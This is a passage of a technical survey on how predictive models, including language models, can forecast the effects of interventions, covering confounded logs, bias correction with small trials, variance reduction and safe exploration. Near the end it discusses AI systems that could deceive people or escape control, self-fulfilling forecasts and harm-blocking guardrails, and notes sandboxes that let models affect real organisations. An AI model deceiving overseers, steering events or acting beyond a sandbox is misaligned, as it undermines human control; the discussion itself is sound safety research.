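In these tests, a forecast that only repeats a confounded association loses points. For example, the manager's forecast from the restart logs would be wrong even about the direction of the effect. The successful forecasts are therefore good evidence that language models can predict some effects of interventions, even though most of their training text is observational.

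These results are weaker evidence about how the models make their forecasts. Economists had tested many job-search programs and tutoring schemes before 2026, and a model may forecast a new trial by adapting the results of similar ones. To test whether models can do more than that, researchers would need to compare the models' forecasts with ones based on earlier trials of the same interventions, on the same questions.

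The choice of interventions is a more serious limitation for consequence predictors. In these human studies, researchers tested only interventions that they had thought of, considered worth testing and could run ethically. Vivalt's sample contains few harmful effects, and the models predicted few, so it is a poor test of whether they would recognise a dangerous action. Even if one intervention in 200 were seriously harmful, a random sample of 21 would have only a 10% chance of including one, and ethical review makes such trials rarer still. Surveys can test mildly harmful messages, and Bickley describes a test in which GPT-4 had to identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to be vaccinated against COVID. That is still far from testing an action that could destroy a database or injure someone.

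The studies also select for outcomes that somebody planned to measure. Vivalt could score a forecast only when the plan described the outcome and the paper reported it in a usable form, so the models were not tested on unexpected side effects. Longer plans tended to produce better forecasts, so a user who proposes an action in one sentence may get a less accurate answer than these results suggest.

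Average effects can also be a poor guide to individual cases. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, one factor's effect depends on another, as when a restart is normally safe but corrupts files during a backup. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that digital twins, models built to imitate specific individuals, don't yet reproduce those individuals' views.

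Jiang and Wang propose a design for negotiations that a company could also use to test a predictive model on its own decisions. Before each decision, the model records a forecast for both possible actions, and a coin flip then determines which one the company takes. The company compares the model's errors with those of two simpler predictors, one that uses only the history and one that uses only each action's average result. Beating the first shows that the model uses the proposed action, and beating the second shows that it also uses the situation.

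Better forecasts still might not lead to better decisions. In the tutoring study that Jiang and Wang found, a change that improved predictions of learners' responses led to the choice of a teaching policy with a lower reward. A planner needs accurate forecasts for the actions it is choosing between, and a model's forecasts for those actions can get worse even as its average score improves.

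## Correcting observational models with a small number of experiments

Jiang and Wang propose that a company make some of its decisions at random. A company that does this collects a few hundred experimental cases alongside a much larger observational log, and can use those cases to correct its predictor as well as test it.

### A small trial and a large log

In the restart logs, outages are 22.3 percentage points more common after a restart than without one. In truth, always restarting lowers the outage rate by 9.6 points compared with never restarting. Suppose the company runs a trial with 100 cases in each arm. The standard error of the estimated effect is

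√(0.096 × 0.904 / 100 + 0.192 × 0.808 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points. The logged difference lies 6.5 standard errors from the true effect, so the trial is almost certain to contradict the logs. But the true effect is only about two standard errors from zero, so the trial has roughly an even chance of showing at the usual 5% level that restarts help.

The textbook method for combining the logged and experimental estimates fails here because it assumes that neither is biased. It weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error. The logged difference has a standard error of only 0.9 points, so it would get 97% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be that restarts raise the outage rate by 21 points.

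Let s be the trial's standard error and b the bias of the logs, which is 31.9 points here. If the logs get weight w and their sampling error is negligible, the expected squared error of the combination is

w²b² + (1−w)²s²

This is smallest when w = s² / (b² + s²), or about 2%. The typical error then falls from 4.92 points to 4.86, so the 10,000 logged moments barely improve the estimate.

The company doesn't know b. If it did, it could subtract b from the logged difference and skip the trial. It has to estimate b by comparing the logs with the trial, so the estimate contains all of the trial's noise. Subtracting this estimate from the logged difference gives back the trial's result. Using it to choose the weight on the logs is also unreliable. If the true bias were 5 points, the best weight would be 49%, but the estimate could easily be 0 or 10 points, which would give a weight of 100% or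 19%. The logs can help only if the analyst knows or assumes something more about the bias.

### Fitting a correction to the bias

One possible assumption is that the bias varies from case to case in a simpler way than the effect does. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, build a method on it. Let x be the recorded features of a case, ω(x) the difference in outcomes that the logs show for such cases, and τ(x) the true effect. The correction is η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x). The method has four steps:

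1. Fit any suitable model to the logs to estimate ω(x).
2. Turn each trial outcome Y into a rough estimate of the effect. With a fair coin flip, this is 2Y for a case that received the action and −2Y for one that did not. Single values are very noisy, but their average is the true effect.
3. Subtract the estimate of ω(x) from each value and fit a linear function of x to the remainders. This function estimates η(x).
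4. Add the correction to ω(x) for every case, including cases unlike any in the trial.

Suppose the company runs its restart trial only on lightly loaded servers. It finds that the change in outages estimated from the logs is too high by 30 points at 20% load and by 34 points at 40% load. Extending this error linearly gives 42 points at 80% load. If the estimate from the logs at that load is a rise of 25 points, the corrected estimate is a fall of 17 points. That correction would be wrong if, for example, more experienced engineers take over at high load and choose restarts for different reasons. Neither dataset would reveal the error, because the trial has no cases at high load.

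The correction can take a form other than linear, as long as it has finitely many parameters and the trial data vary enough to determine them. Kallus and colleagues point out that a correction of zero is also linear, so their assumption is weaker than assuming the logs contain every confounder. They also require that the logs include the kinds of cases seen in the trial, and that taking part in the trial does not itself change the outcome.

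They tested the method on data from a Tennessee experiment that began in 1985 and randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. Of the 4,218 pupils they used, they set aside about 280 to 1,400 from rural and inner-city schools as the small trial. To make the rest misleading, they deleted the higher-scoring half of the pupils in small classes. They also hid the type of area each school was in. The method estimated effects for held-out pupils more accurately than standard methods that used only one of the two datasets.

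Kallus and colleagues call the deletion confounding, but it is closer to selective recording, because it depends on the pupils' test scores from after the classes. The method corrects whatever gap it finds between the logs and the trial, so it works for either problem, but the gap can't be used to tell which one caused it.

### One hidden state behind both kinds of data

*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) trains one world model on both kinds of data. In its example, a light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens a door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind learner watches someone who can see the light's colour. That person presses A 90% of the time on red and 40% of the time on green.

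| Button | Door opens after it in the logs | Range consistent with the logs | True chance if the learner presses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 54–84% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 24–94% | 40% |

A learner who trusted the percentages in the logs would choose B, the worse button. Manski's ranges hold however the person chose. Suppose the learner tries each button ten times and the door opens five times for each. The logs rule out any chance below 54% for A, so the learner raises its estimate for A from 50% to 54% and correctly prefers A.

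The world model does this without computing the ranges. It contains a hidden state and probabilities for how the state starts, how actions change it and what the learner observes. Both datasets share these probabilities and differ only in the rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the hidden state in the logs but only on the recorded history in the learner's own trials. Training finds the probabilities that best explain all the data together. To forecast the result of its own action, the learner then uses the shared probabilities and discards the rule for choosing actions in the logs.

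Gasse and colleagues describe the resulting estimate as unbiased if the model has at least as many hidden states as the environment. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow, because raising low estimates to 54% and leaving high ones unchanged pushes the average up. They tested the method on the door and on a puzzle in which an agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger. With 512 logged samples, the combined model needed fewer trials to learn than a model that ignored the logs or one that treated them as experimental data. Both problems are tiny, and Gasse and colleagues concede that learning a hidden-state model is an added difficulty.

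The logs would improve the restart trial's estimate only modestly. The trial's 95% interval for the outage rate under constant restarts would run from about 4% to 15%, and the logs rule out anything below 7.4%. The logs help even less with long plans. If the person in the logs takes the plan's action 70% of the time at every step, the range for the probability of a given sequence of results is 30 percentage points wide after one step and 97 after ten.

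The logs become much more useful if the experimenter also records what the expert wanted to do. Gasse and colleagues attribute this idea to a 2015 paper by Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl. An engineer's wish to restart reflects what the engineer privately knows about trouble. The logs already show what happened when engineers did what they wanted, so the experiment only has to show what happens when they do the opposite.

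| What the engineers want | Share of moments | Outages with a restart | Outages without a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| To restart | 26% | 28.3% (logs) | 56.6% (needs an experiment) |
| To leave the service alone | 74% | 3.0% (needs an experiment) | 6.1% (logs) |

The company could overrule its engineers at 100 randomly chosen moments of each kind. Averaging down each column with weights of 26% and 74% would then give the outage rate for each policy. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary trial, which also used 200 cases. This method requires no assumption about the form of the bias, but the engineers must behave as they did in the logs. The drawback is that about 57 of the 100 refused restarts would end in an outage, compared with 28 if the engineers had been allowed to go ahead.

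### Errors that spread through linked services

Many systems consist of modules that affect one another, such as a shop's payment and shipping services. Song and Cai analyse how confounding in one module affects forecasts for the others. They start from the best possible observational predictor, trained on unlimited logs. When someone intervenes, this predictor's expected squared error equals the correct predictor's plus the squared gap between their forecasts. For a restart, the correct forecast of 9.6% has an expected squared error of 0.087, and the observational forecast of 28.3% adds 0.187², or 0.035.

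In a linear system, the gap is γVμ, where μ is the difference between the hidden factor's average under intervention and its average in the matching logged cases, and γ and V describe how that factor affects the module. Multiplying the strengths of the links along each path to a later module, then adding the results, gives the amount of error there per unit of error in the first module. If payments affect shipping directly with strength 0.5, and also through stock levels with strength 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, an error of 1 in the payment forecast becomes 0.9 in the shipping forecast. If the second path had strength −0.4, the shipping error would be only 0.1.

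Their method, CausalCompose, keeps a separate model for each module and uses the results of actions to find the links between them. In each trial of a possible link, an action on the first module takes place with probability q, and the method detects the second module's response with probability r. It keeps a link after one detected response. For E true links and N independent trials of each, the probability of missing any of them is at most

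E × exp(−Nqr)

To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(E/δ) / (qr)

With 20 links, a 5% chance of failure, q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the bound is ln(400)/0.05, or about 120 trials per link. If each trial tests only one link, the total is about 2,400. With 200 links, the bound would rise only to about 166 trials per link, while doubling q would halve the bound for any number of links.

The bound covers missed links but not false ones. If a coincidence looks like a response in 1% of trials, then 120 trials give a 70% chance of accepting a link that doesn't exist, and more trials raise that chance. CausalCompose also checks that responses repeat with a consistent direction and delay, which should help, but the theorem doesn't cover this check. The method also treats every action an agent takes as an intervention. This is reasonable when the log contains everything the agent used to choose,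 but human engineers often act on information that isn't logged, so using their logs would reintroduce confounding.

Finding the links is also not enough if the module models are poor. Song and Cai prove that the causal model keeps its advantage when the squared error from confounding exceeds

ε × (sum of the total link strengths leading to the module)²

where ε is the largest squared error of any module's own model. With ε = 0.01 and strengths that sum to 3, the confounding must add more than 0.09. Feedback can also magnify errors. If each trip round a loop halves an error, the accumulated error is twice the original, but if each trip enlarges it by 10%, the total grows without limit.

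In their artificial system, strengthening the hidden factor from zero to its maximum raised the observational model's mean squared error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. These results show that the mechanism works as derived, but Song and Cai chose the strength of the confounding themselves. They then tested language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld and on customer service for a shop and an airline in the τ-bench benchmark. The table gives success rates.

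| World model | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Observational sequence model | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal structure supplied | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

CausalCompose had the highest success rate in all three, but its structure can't have been more correct than the true one, so something else must have contributed. It also checks an action's prerequisites, blocks doubtful actions and compares each result with the forecast. Presentation matters too, since in another τ-bench test, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true structure from 45% to 75% without changing that structure.

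The samples may also be small. The household test had 134 tasks, so the lead over the sequence model is about two standard errors if the runs were independent. Many of the τ-bench rates are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the benchmark run covered only a few dozen tasks. Song and Cai advise against reading the agent results as precise rankings. The experiments measured task completion, not forecast accuracy, so they don't show how much confounding the method removed.

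### Supplying the actions that video lacks

In robotics, the larger dataset often contains no actions. V-JEPA 2 (2025), a world model from Meta, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of each clip. Meta then kept that network fixed and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, with the arm's movements as an input. A planner could use the combined model to pick up and place objects in laboratories that did not appear in the recordings.

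The robot data in this design supply the action labels that the video lacks. The model first learns from video what scenes look like and how they tend to develop, then learns from the robot data which movement produces which change. The robot data don't correct confounding, because people controlled the arm in the recordings and may have acted on information that the camera didn't record.

### Fine-tuning on past experiments

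When a new experiment is impractical, developers can train a model on past ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American survey experiments. They trained two open language models to predict a participant's answer from their demographics, the experimental condition and the question. These data are interventional because the original researchers assigned the conditions at random.

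The main test compared predicted and real distributions of answers in 40 studies not used in training. It measured the difference by Wasserstein distance, the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, with the full range of answers scaled to 1.

| Predictor | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 |
| All answers equally likely | 0.203 |
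| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 0.151 |
| Resampled real answers | 0.125 |

Before training, Qwen did no better than a baseline that treats all answers as equally likely. Training closed about two thirds of the gap to the last row, which reflects the random variation in the real answers. Generalising within a study was easier. Training a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, on three quarters of the conditions reduced its distance on the others from 0.219 to 0.063.

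Accuracy on individuals fell, from 72.9% to 69.5% for Qwen. This can happen when a model learns the right spread of answers. If a third of people each answer 1, 4 and 7, always predicting 4 gives an average error of 2 points, while drawing predictions from the true distribution gives an average error of 2.7. A company that wants the range of likely reactions should still prefer the model that draws from the distribution.

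However, a model can have a small average distance and still get the effect wrong. Suppose the average answer on a seven-point scale is 4.0 in one condition and 4.2 in the other, and a model predicts the first condition's distribution for both. It misses the whole effect, but its average distance could be as low as 0.017. The training also can't correct the forecast for an intervention unlike any in the 210 studies, all of which were surveys.

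Developers can also add real results without retraining. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to predict the outcomes of proposed AI experiments from records of past ones. It then runs a few of the proposals with the highest forecasts and adds their outcomes to the records. This checks the forecasts that are most likely to be too high. The paper also describes another system, WMRL, which rescales a model's forecasts with an increasing function fitted to real results. Rescaling can fix forecasts that are all too high, but it preserves their order, so it could not turn the logged outage rates of 28.3% with a restart and 6.1% without one into the true rates of 9.6% and 19.2%.

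### Using forecasts to sharpen a trial

A company can also estimate the effect from the trial and use a model's forecasts only to reduce noise. Suppose a language model reads the incident notes before each coin flip and forecasts the risk of an outage. By chance, the restarted group may contain more high-risk moments than the group that wasn't restarted. An analyst can adjust for this by adding the forecast as a covariate to the regression that estimates the effect.

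Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, argue that this standard regression is all that is needed. If the forecasts have a correlation of ρ with the outcomes in each arm, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by

1 − ρ²

With ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the restart trial falls from 4.9 to 4.3 points, as if the trial had a third more cases. If the forecasts are useless, the regression gives them a weight near zero, so the result is close to the ordinary difference between the arms. A biased forecast doesn't bias the estimated effect, because the coin flip makes it equally likely to fall in either arm.

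This protection depends on how the analyst uses the forecasts. Arbour and colleagues compared several methods on two survey experiments, one on organ donation and one on green energy, with 600 people each. One method uses a language model's prediction to fill in the answer each person would have given in the other condition. It changed the estimated effect from +4.4 to −27.8 points for organ donation and from +24.7 to −19.6 for green energy. Another method corrects the average bias of the predictions but always gives them full weight. It raised the variance by 36% in the organ donation experiment, where the correlation was only about 0.13.

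The regression never did harm in these tests, but its benefits were modest. It reduced the variance by 2.1% for organ donation and 13.7% for green energy. In an experiment on an online platform's search results, forecasts alone reduced the variance by 1.3%, compared with 15.5% for each user's past behaviour.

CALM, a method that Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, introduce, is designed for trials that collect text as well as ordinary data. It subtracts from each forecast the part that the ordinary data already predict, then weights the remainder by how well it tracks the real outcomes for that treatment and type of participant. To estimate the average outcome under one treatment, it multiplies this term by

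1 − 1(T=t) / e

where 1(T=t) is 1 for participants who received treatment t and 0 for the others, and e is the probability of receiving it. With a fair coin, the factor is −1 for half of the participants and +1 for the rest. It averages zero, so even a badly biased forecast adds nothing to the estimate on average.

Ruan and colleagues report that simply adding forecasts as covariates can make confidence intervals too narrow, which seems to conflict with the advice of Arbour and colleagues. The difference may lie in how the model makes its forecasts. CALM can put examples from the trial itself in the prompt, which makes the forecasts depend on one another, so it averages over many random sets of examples. Arbour and colleagues recommend plain regression for models that have seen none of the trial's outcomes, and they split the data when a model trains on those outcomes.

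Text seems to offer the largest gains. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) re-analysed a trial that made some scientific papers free to read and counted citations three years later. They had a small language model compare pairs of abstracts, and used the number of comparisons each paper won as a covariate. In one setting, this improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. Comparing pairs worked better than asking the model for predictions directly. When Lowe and colleagues asked it which defendants in another study would reoffend, it predicted that none would.

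The trial's papers date from 2007, so a model's training text may include their citation counts, a risk in re-analysing any old experiment. If so, its forecast would partly reflect the effect of free access. The forecast would then depend on which papers the researchers had made free, and randomisation would no longer protect the estimate from bias.

### Which fault each method addresses

| Method | Experimental data | What it does | Main condition |
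|---|---|---|---|
| Kallus and colleagues | A trial on part of the population | Corrects confounding | The bias has a simple form that holds outside the trial |
| Gasse and colleagues | The learner's own trials | Corrects confounding | Both datasets come from the same environment |
| Song and Cai | Actions on each module | Corrects confounding between modules | The log contains everything that guided the actions |
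| V-JEPA 2 | None required, only recordings with actions | Supplies missing action labels | The operators had no relevant private information |
| Kolluri and colleagues | Past randomised experiments | Teaches effects of similar interventions | The new intervention resembles the old ones |
| Arbour, Ruan, Lowe and their colleagues | A new trial of the action | Reduces noise in the trial's estimate | Forecasts don't depend on who received the action |

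The methods in the last row don't change the language model. They give the company a better estimate for the action it tested, but the model's next forecast will contain the same bias. Even a corrected model is more reliable only for actions related to those in the experiments. A restart trial measures the bias in estimates about restarts drawn from the logs, but engineers may have quite different reasons for rolling back to an older version, so the bias for rollbacks may be different. Correcting the forecast for a rollback requires trying rollbacks, which may be too dangerous to do at random.

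## Safe exploration and the experiments a predictor needs

A company has to try some rollbacks to forecast their effects accurately, but its safety rules may forbid that. Suppose the company allows an action only if the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence is below a limit. For an action nobody has taken, the evidence alone is consistent with any rate from 0% to 100%, so the rule forbids it. The action then never appears in future records, so positivity fails and the company never gets the data that could show the action is safe.

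### Why overcautious forecasts last

Suppose the usual repair for a fault fails 20% of the time, and nobody has tried a rollback. The predictor gives 90% probability to a theory in which rollbacks fail 40% of the time, and 10% to one in which they fail 5% of the time. It therefore forecasts a failure rate of 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5%, or 36.5%. The company forbids any repair with a forecast above 25%, so rollbacks are never tried. If their true failure rate is 5%, the company won't find out, because records of the usual repair fit both theories equally well and don't change the probabilities, however many the company collects.

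The company does discover the opposite mistake, underestimating the risk. If the forecast failure rate is 5% and the true rate is 40%, the company starts using rollbacks and can expect about eight failures in the first 20, instead of one. That is enough to correct the forecast, but only after the failures have happened. If a failure would be a disaster, the company may not learn that the forecast was too low until a disaster occurs.

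Over time, experience corrects the forecasts that were too optimistic but not those that were too pessimistic. An audit of the actions the company takes could find the forecasts accurate, because the remaining errors are about actions it forbids.

Banning an action that people used to take does produce some evidence. After the manager forbids restarts, 1,920 of every 10,000 moments end in an outage. If nothing else has changed, 448 of these outages come at moments when the engineers would not have restarted the service, and the other 1,472 come at moments when they would have. That is twice the 736 that followed restarts in the old logs, so the restarts helped. We can't make this comparison for rollbacks, because the old logs contain none.

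### How many trials a rare failure takes

If an action fails with probability p and trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. With 200 trials and no failures, we can only rule out failure rates above about 1.5%.

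The testing itself can do harm. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the company should expect three failures in 30,000 trials. Even an action ten times safer than that limit has a 26% chance of failing at least once in those trials. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test.

An engineer can reduce the number of tests by assuming more about how a disaster would happen. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail together. After 300 tests of each without a failure, the engineer can put each failure rate below 1 in 100. If the safeguards fail independently, they fail together less than once in 10,000 times. This takes 600 tests instead of 30,000, although the confidence that both limits hold is only about 90%. But if a power cut disables both safeguards once in 1,000 times, the true rate of joint failure is at least ten times the calculated limit, and the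 600 separate tests could easily miss it.

### Expanding a known safe set

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015 for tuning machines while they run, saves trials by assuming that similar settings are similarly safe. It starts from at least one setting that the operator knows is safe. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty for every setting, then predicts the safety of the others. In the version that *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) analyses, an untried setting a joins the safe set if some setting z already in the set satisfies

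l(z) − L × |z − a| ≥ 0

Here l(z) is the low end of the range for z's safety margin, and L is the most the margin can change per unit of distance.

Suppose a company wants to know how heavily loaded a server can be and still restart safely. At 40% load, a restart finishes at least 6 seconds before users' requests time out. If each extra point of load shortens that margin by at most half a second, restarts are safe up to 52% load. A trial at 52% might show a margin of at least 3 seconds, which would extend the safe range to 58%. The SafeOpt algorithm identifies settings that could enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best so far, and tests the one whose outcome is most uncertain. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses this method to tune a drone, starting from a single safe controller.

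The guarantee depends on L. If each point of load actually adds a second, the first step, from 40% to 52%, uses up 12 seconds when the company has only 6 to spare. If the company cautiously sets L at 2 seconds, the first step goes no further than 43%. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding an upper limit for L is not trivial in practice. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which extends the approach to environments with random outcomes, also takes L as given. Some dangers aren't smooth. A backup is either running or not, so restarts at ever higher loads give no warning of what a restart does during a backup.

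Newer methods also need a safe starting point. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) assume that the operator can supply one, but there may be no known safe starting point for an entirely new kind of action.

Exploration can also stop too early. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* proves that the safe set must grow after a limited number of trials unless the algorithm's rules make growth impossible. Growth can be impossible even when better settings exist, if a region that looks unsafe separates them from the safe set. *GoSafe* (2021) demonstrates this on a Furuta pendulum, which swings from a rotating arm. SafeOpt reached only the best setting in its initial safe region, while GoSafe found a better one outside it.

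*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method in which a better model enlarges the zone where a controller may act, and data from that zone improve the model. The paper proves that this process converges to an equilibrium. On classic control tasks, the method reached it within a few rounds without breaking a safety constraint. At equilibrium, though, the model will keep any remaining false predictions of danger outside the zone.

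Some methods learn from violations instead of trying to prevent them all. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts the width of its safety ranges after each trial. A violation moves the adjustment by η(1−α) and a safe trial moves it back by ηα, where α is the target violation rate and η is a step size. With a target of 5%, one violation moves the adjustment as far as 19 safe trials move it back. Allowing some violations could be reasonable when the harm is a slow web page, but not when it is a lost database.

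### Trials that limit the damage

A company can also make sure that a failed trial does little harm. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) lets an explorer enter a state only if it can get there safely and return. Similarly, a company can copy its database before trying a rollback and restore the copy if something goes wrong. This works only if the damage shows up while the copy still exists and restoring the copy undoes it, which would not be true of a leak of customer data.

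Trying the action on one server out of 1,000 also limits the damage, but the result applies to all 1,000 only if the effect doesn't depend on scale. Restarting one server moves its work to the other 999, while restarting all of them at once leaves no server running to take the work.

In a staged release, the company might give a new version to 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, then 10,000, then everyone. If the version destroys the data of one customer in 10,000, the first stage has a 9.5% chance of revealing the fault, and the second has a 63% chance. The company also has to assume that harm appears before the next stage begins. Early customers are more likely to resemble the rest if they are chosen at random.

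A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but the results only put a bound on the simulator's own failure rate. If real disks fail under heavy load and the simulated ones don't, no number of runs will reveal the problem. A sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the real software, matches the real system more closely, but it has to stay isolated. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let models affect real organisations, so an action in a supposed simulation can be a real intervention.

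Sometimes an unplanned event makes it possible to measure an action's effects. If a power cut restarts half of a company's servers, engineers can compare them with the other half. This natural experiment works only if the power cut had nothing to do with the servers' condition, which would be false if overloaded servers had tripped the circuit breaker. Nobody can schedule natural experiments, and the ones that involve catastrophic actions are accidents.

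### Choosing the most informative experiments

When a company can run only a few experiments, it should choose ones whose results would distinguish between the theories it takes seriously. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, a paper from February 2026, trains a small language model to choose interventions in artificial systems. The causal graph is given, and a separate learner works out the equations. At each step, the language model proposes four interventions. A program tests how much each would improve a copy of the learner, carries out the best one, and trains the language model to prefer it to the worst.

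In a system of five variables, the learner's median total error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method of choosing experiments. The language model made 99.8% of its interventions on two variables that jointly determine a third, because the learner needed data in which they varied to learn how they combine. With 30 variables, the learner's lowest error during training averaged 1.95, compared with about 5.8 for three simple rules. But its error at the end of training averaged 4.13, with a standard deviation of 3.61 across three runs, so the advantage was unstable.

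The method has no safety limit. To compare the four proposed interventions, the program carries out all of them in the environment but counts only the chosen one towards the budget. The paper's defence is that the Bayesian method also examines many candidates at each step and that extra data didn't help the simple rules. On a real server, however, all four interventions would take effect, including the worst.

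Current language models don't always experiment well without such training. *CausaLab: A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery* describes a simulated laboratory in which an agent studies records of crystals, changes a limited number of properties and then predicts the frequency of a different crystal. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 solved 92% of tasks with six variables from observation alone, but its F1 score for identifying the causal links was only 0.471, where 1 is perfect. Agents that combined observation with interventions identified the links better, but even strong agents struggled with interventions alone and often stopped too soon.

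The most informative experiment may also be the most dangerous. Suppose one theory predicts that a rollback will certainly destroy the database and another predicts that it certainly won't. Trying the rollback yields 1 bit of information if the theories are equally probable, but only 0.08 bits if the first has a probability of 1%. A limit on risk therefore rules out the direct trials that would be most informative.

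An indirect trial can sometimes replace a dangerous one. If the danger is that an old version of a company's software can't read new files, the company can have that version open a copy of one file. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) automates a similar idea by choosing the safe trials that reveal most about the safety of settings not yet known to be safe.

### Should a predictor experiment?

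The impossibility proofs are a reason to let predictors experiment, since passive records leave some effects undetermined. Refusing to experiment also means giving up possible benefits. Suppose the company with the untried rollback repairs 1,000 faults a year and tries rollbacks on 20 of them. If the pessimistic theory is right, the trial causes four extra failures. If the optimistic theory is right, switching to rollbacks prevents 150 failures a year. Even if the optimistic theory has only a 10% chance of being right, the expected benefit is 15 failures prevented in the first year, compared with an expected 3.6 extra failures from the trial. Twenty trials are usually enough to tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 40%.

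This argument works because a failed repair is a limited loss, but it doesn't settle whether the predictor itself should carry out the trial. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that powerful AI systems that pursue goals could deceive people or escape their control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part generates causal theories from data, and another averages their predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. If two equally good theories disagree about whether an action is harmful, the forecast reflects both instead of arbitrarily following one. People could then use the forecasts as a guardrail that blocks any action whose probability of harm is above a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of checking a software patch this way before an AI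 agent deploys it.

Under the proposal, the Scientist AI would suggest the experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty most, its guardrail would screen out dangerous ones, and people would carry out the rest. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle be enough to determine the laws of physics. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether the system that makes the forecasts should also choose actions and learn directly from their results.

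*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation stricter by requiring training on a fixed dataset. Observations of what happened after a forecast can be added only to the dataset for a future training run. This is meant to avoid rewarding the predictor for steering events, for example by making self-fulfilling forecasts. However, the predictor may repeat a mistaken forecast until the next run.

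Reporting uncertainty doesn't remove it, either. The 36.5% chance of failure that the predictor gives rollbacks reflects its uncertainty, but a guardrail with a 25% limit would block them indefinitely. The averaging also covers only the theories the system has found, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no feasible search could guarantee finding all the good ones.

The safety proof in the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, which is that training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm, as if it had a hidden goal. The proof does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data. Whether the data are sufficient to recognise the relevant hazards is, in the paper's words, "not settled by our theorems". LawZero, the organisation developing the design, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to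 test them.

### An untried action that could be catastrophic

Suppose a bank wants to convert all its accounts to a new format in one irreversible step. Nobody has done this on its system, and a failure would destroy the records. The bank will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure.

Direct experiment can't show in advance whether the full conversion is safe, because the first full trial is the conversion itself. The bank can convert copies of the accounts, or a few real ones, but these tests would miss a fault that appears only when every account changes at once. SafeOpt would need a safe starting point and outcomes that change smoothly between small conversions and the full one.

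A predictor that doesn't act might do better if the conversion is a new combination of familiar processes. The 2026 paper requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that also governed some past event. Disks and networks will probably behave as they did before, so the predictor could combine what it has learned about each. But the paper's accuracy guarantee applies to the questions people typically ask and allows overconfident answers to rare ones, which could easily include questions about a unique conversion. The paper compares these errors to the failures of established scientific theories when experiments probe untested conditions.

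Suppose the predictor gives a 2% probability to a theory in which the conversion destroys the records. The forecast is 200 times the bank's limit, so the guardrail blocks the conversion. But waiting may also be unsafe. If a flaw in the old format has a 1% chance of destroying the records, the bank faces an unacceptable risk whether or not it converts them. The guardrail in the 2026 paper allows for this by comparing the odds of harm from acting with the odds from abstaining. Here converting still doubles the odds, so the bank needs more evidence before it goes ahead.

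It could look for a test on copies that would fail 90% of the time if the pessimistic theory were true and always succeed if it were false. Each success divides the odds of the pessimistic theory by ten, so three independent successes would reduce its probability from 2% to about 1 in 50,000, well below the limit. Three tests can replace 30,000 only because the bank assumes it knows every way the conversion could fail. If the conversion could also fail in a way that none of the predictor's theories includes, the three successes may provide no evidence about that failure.
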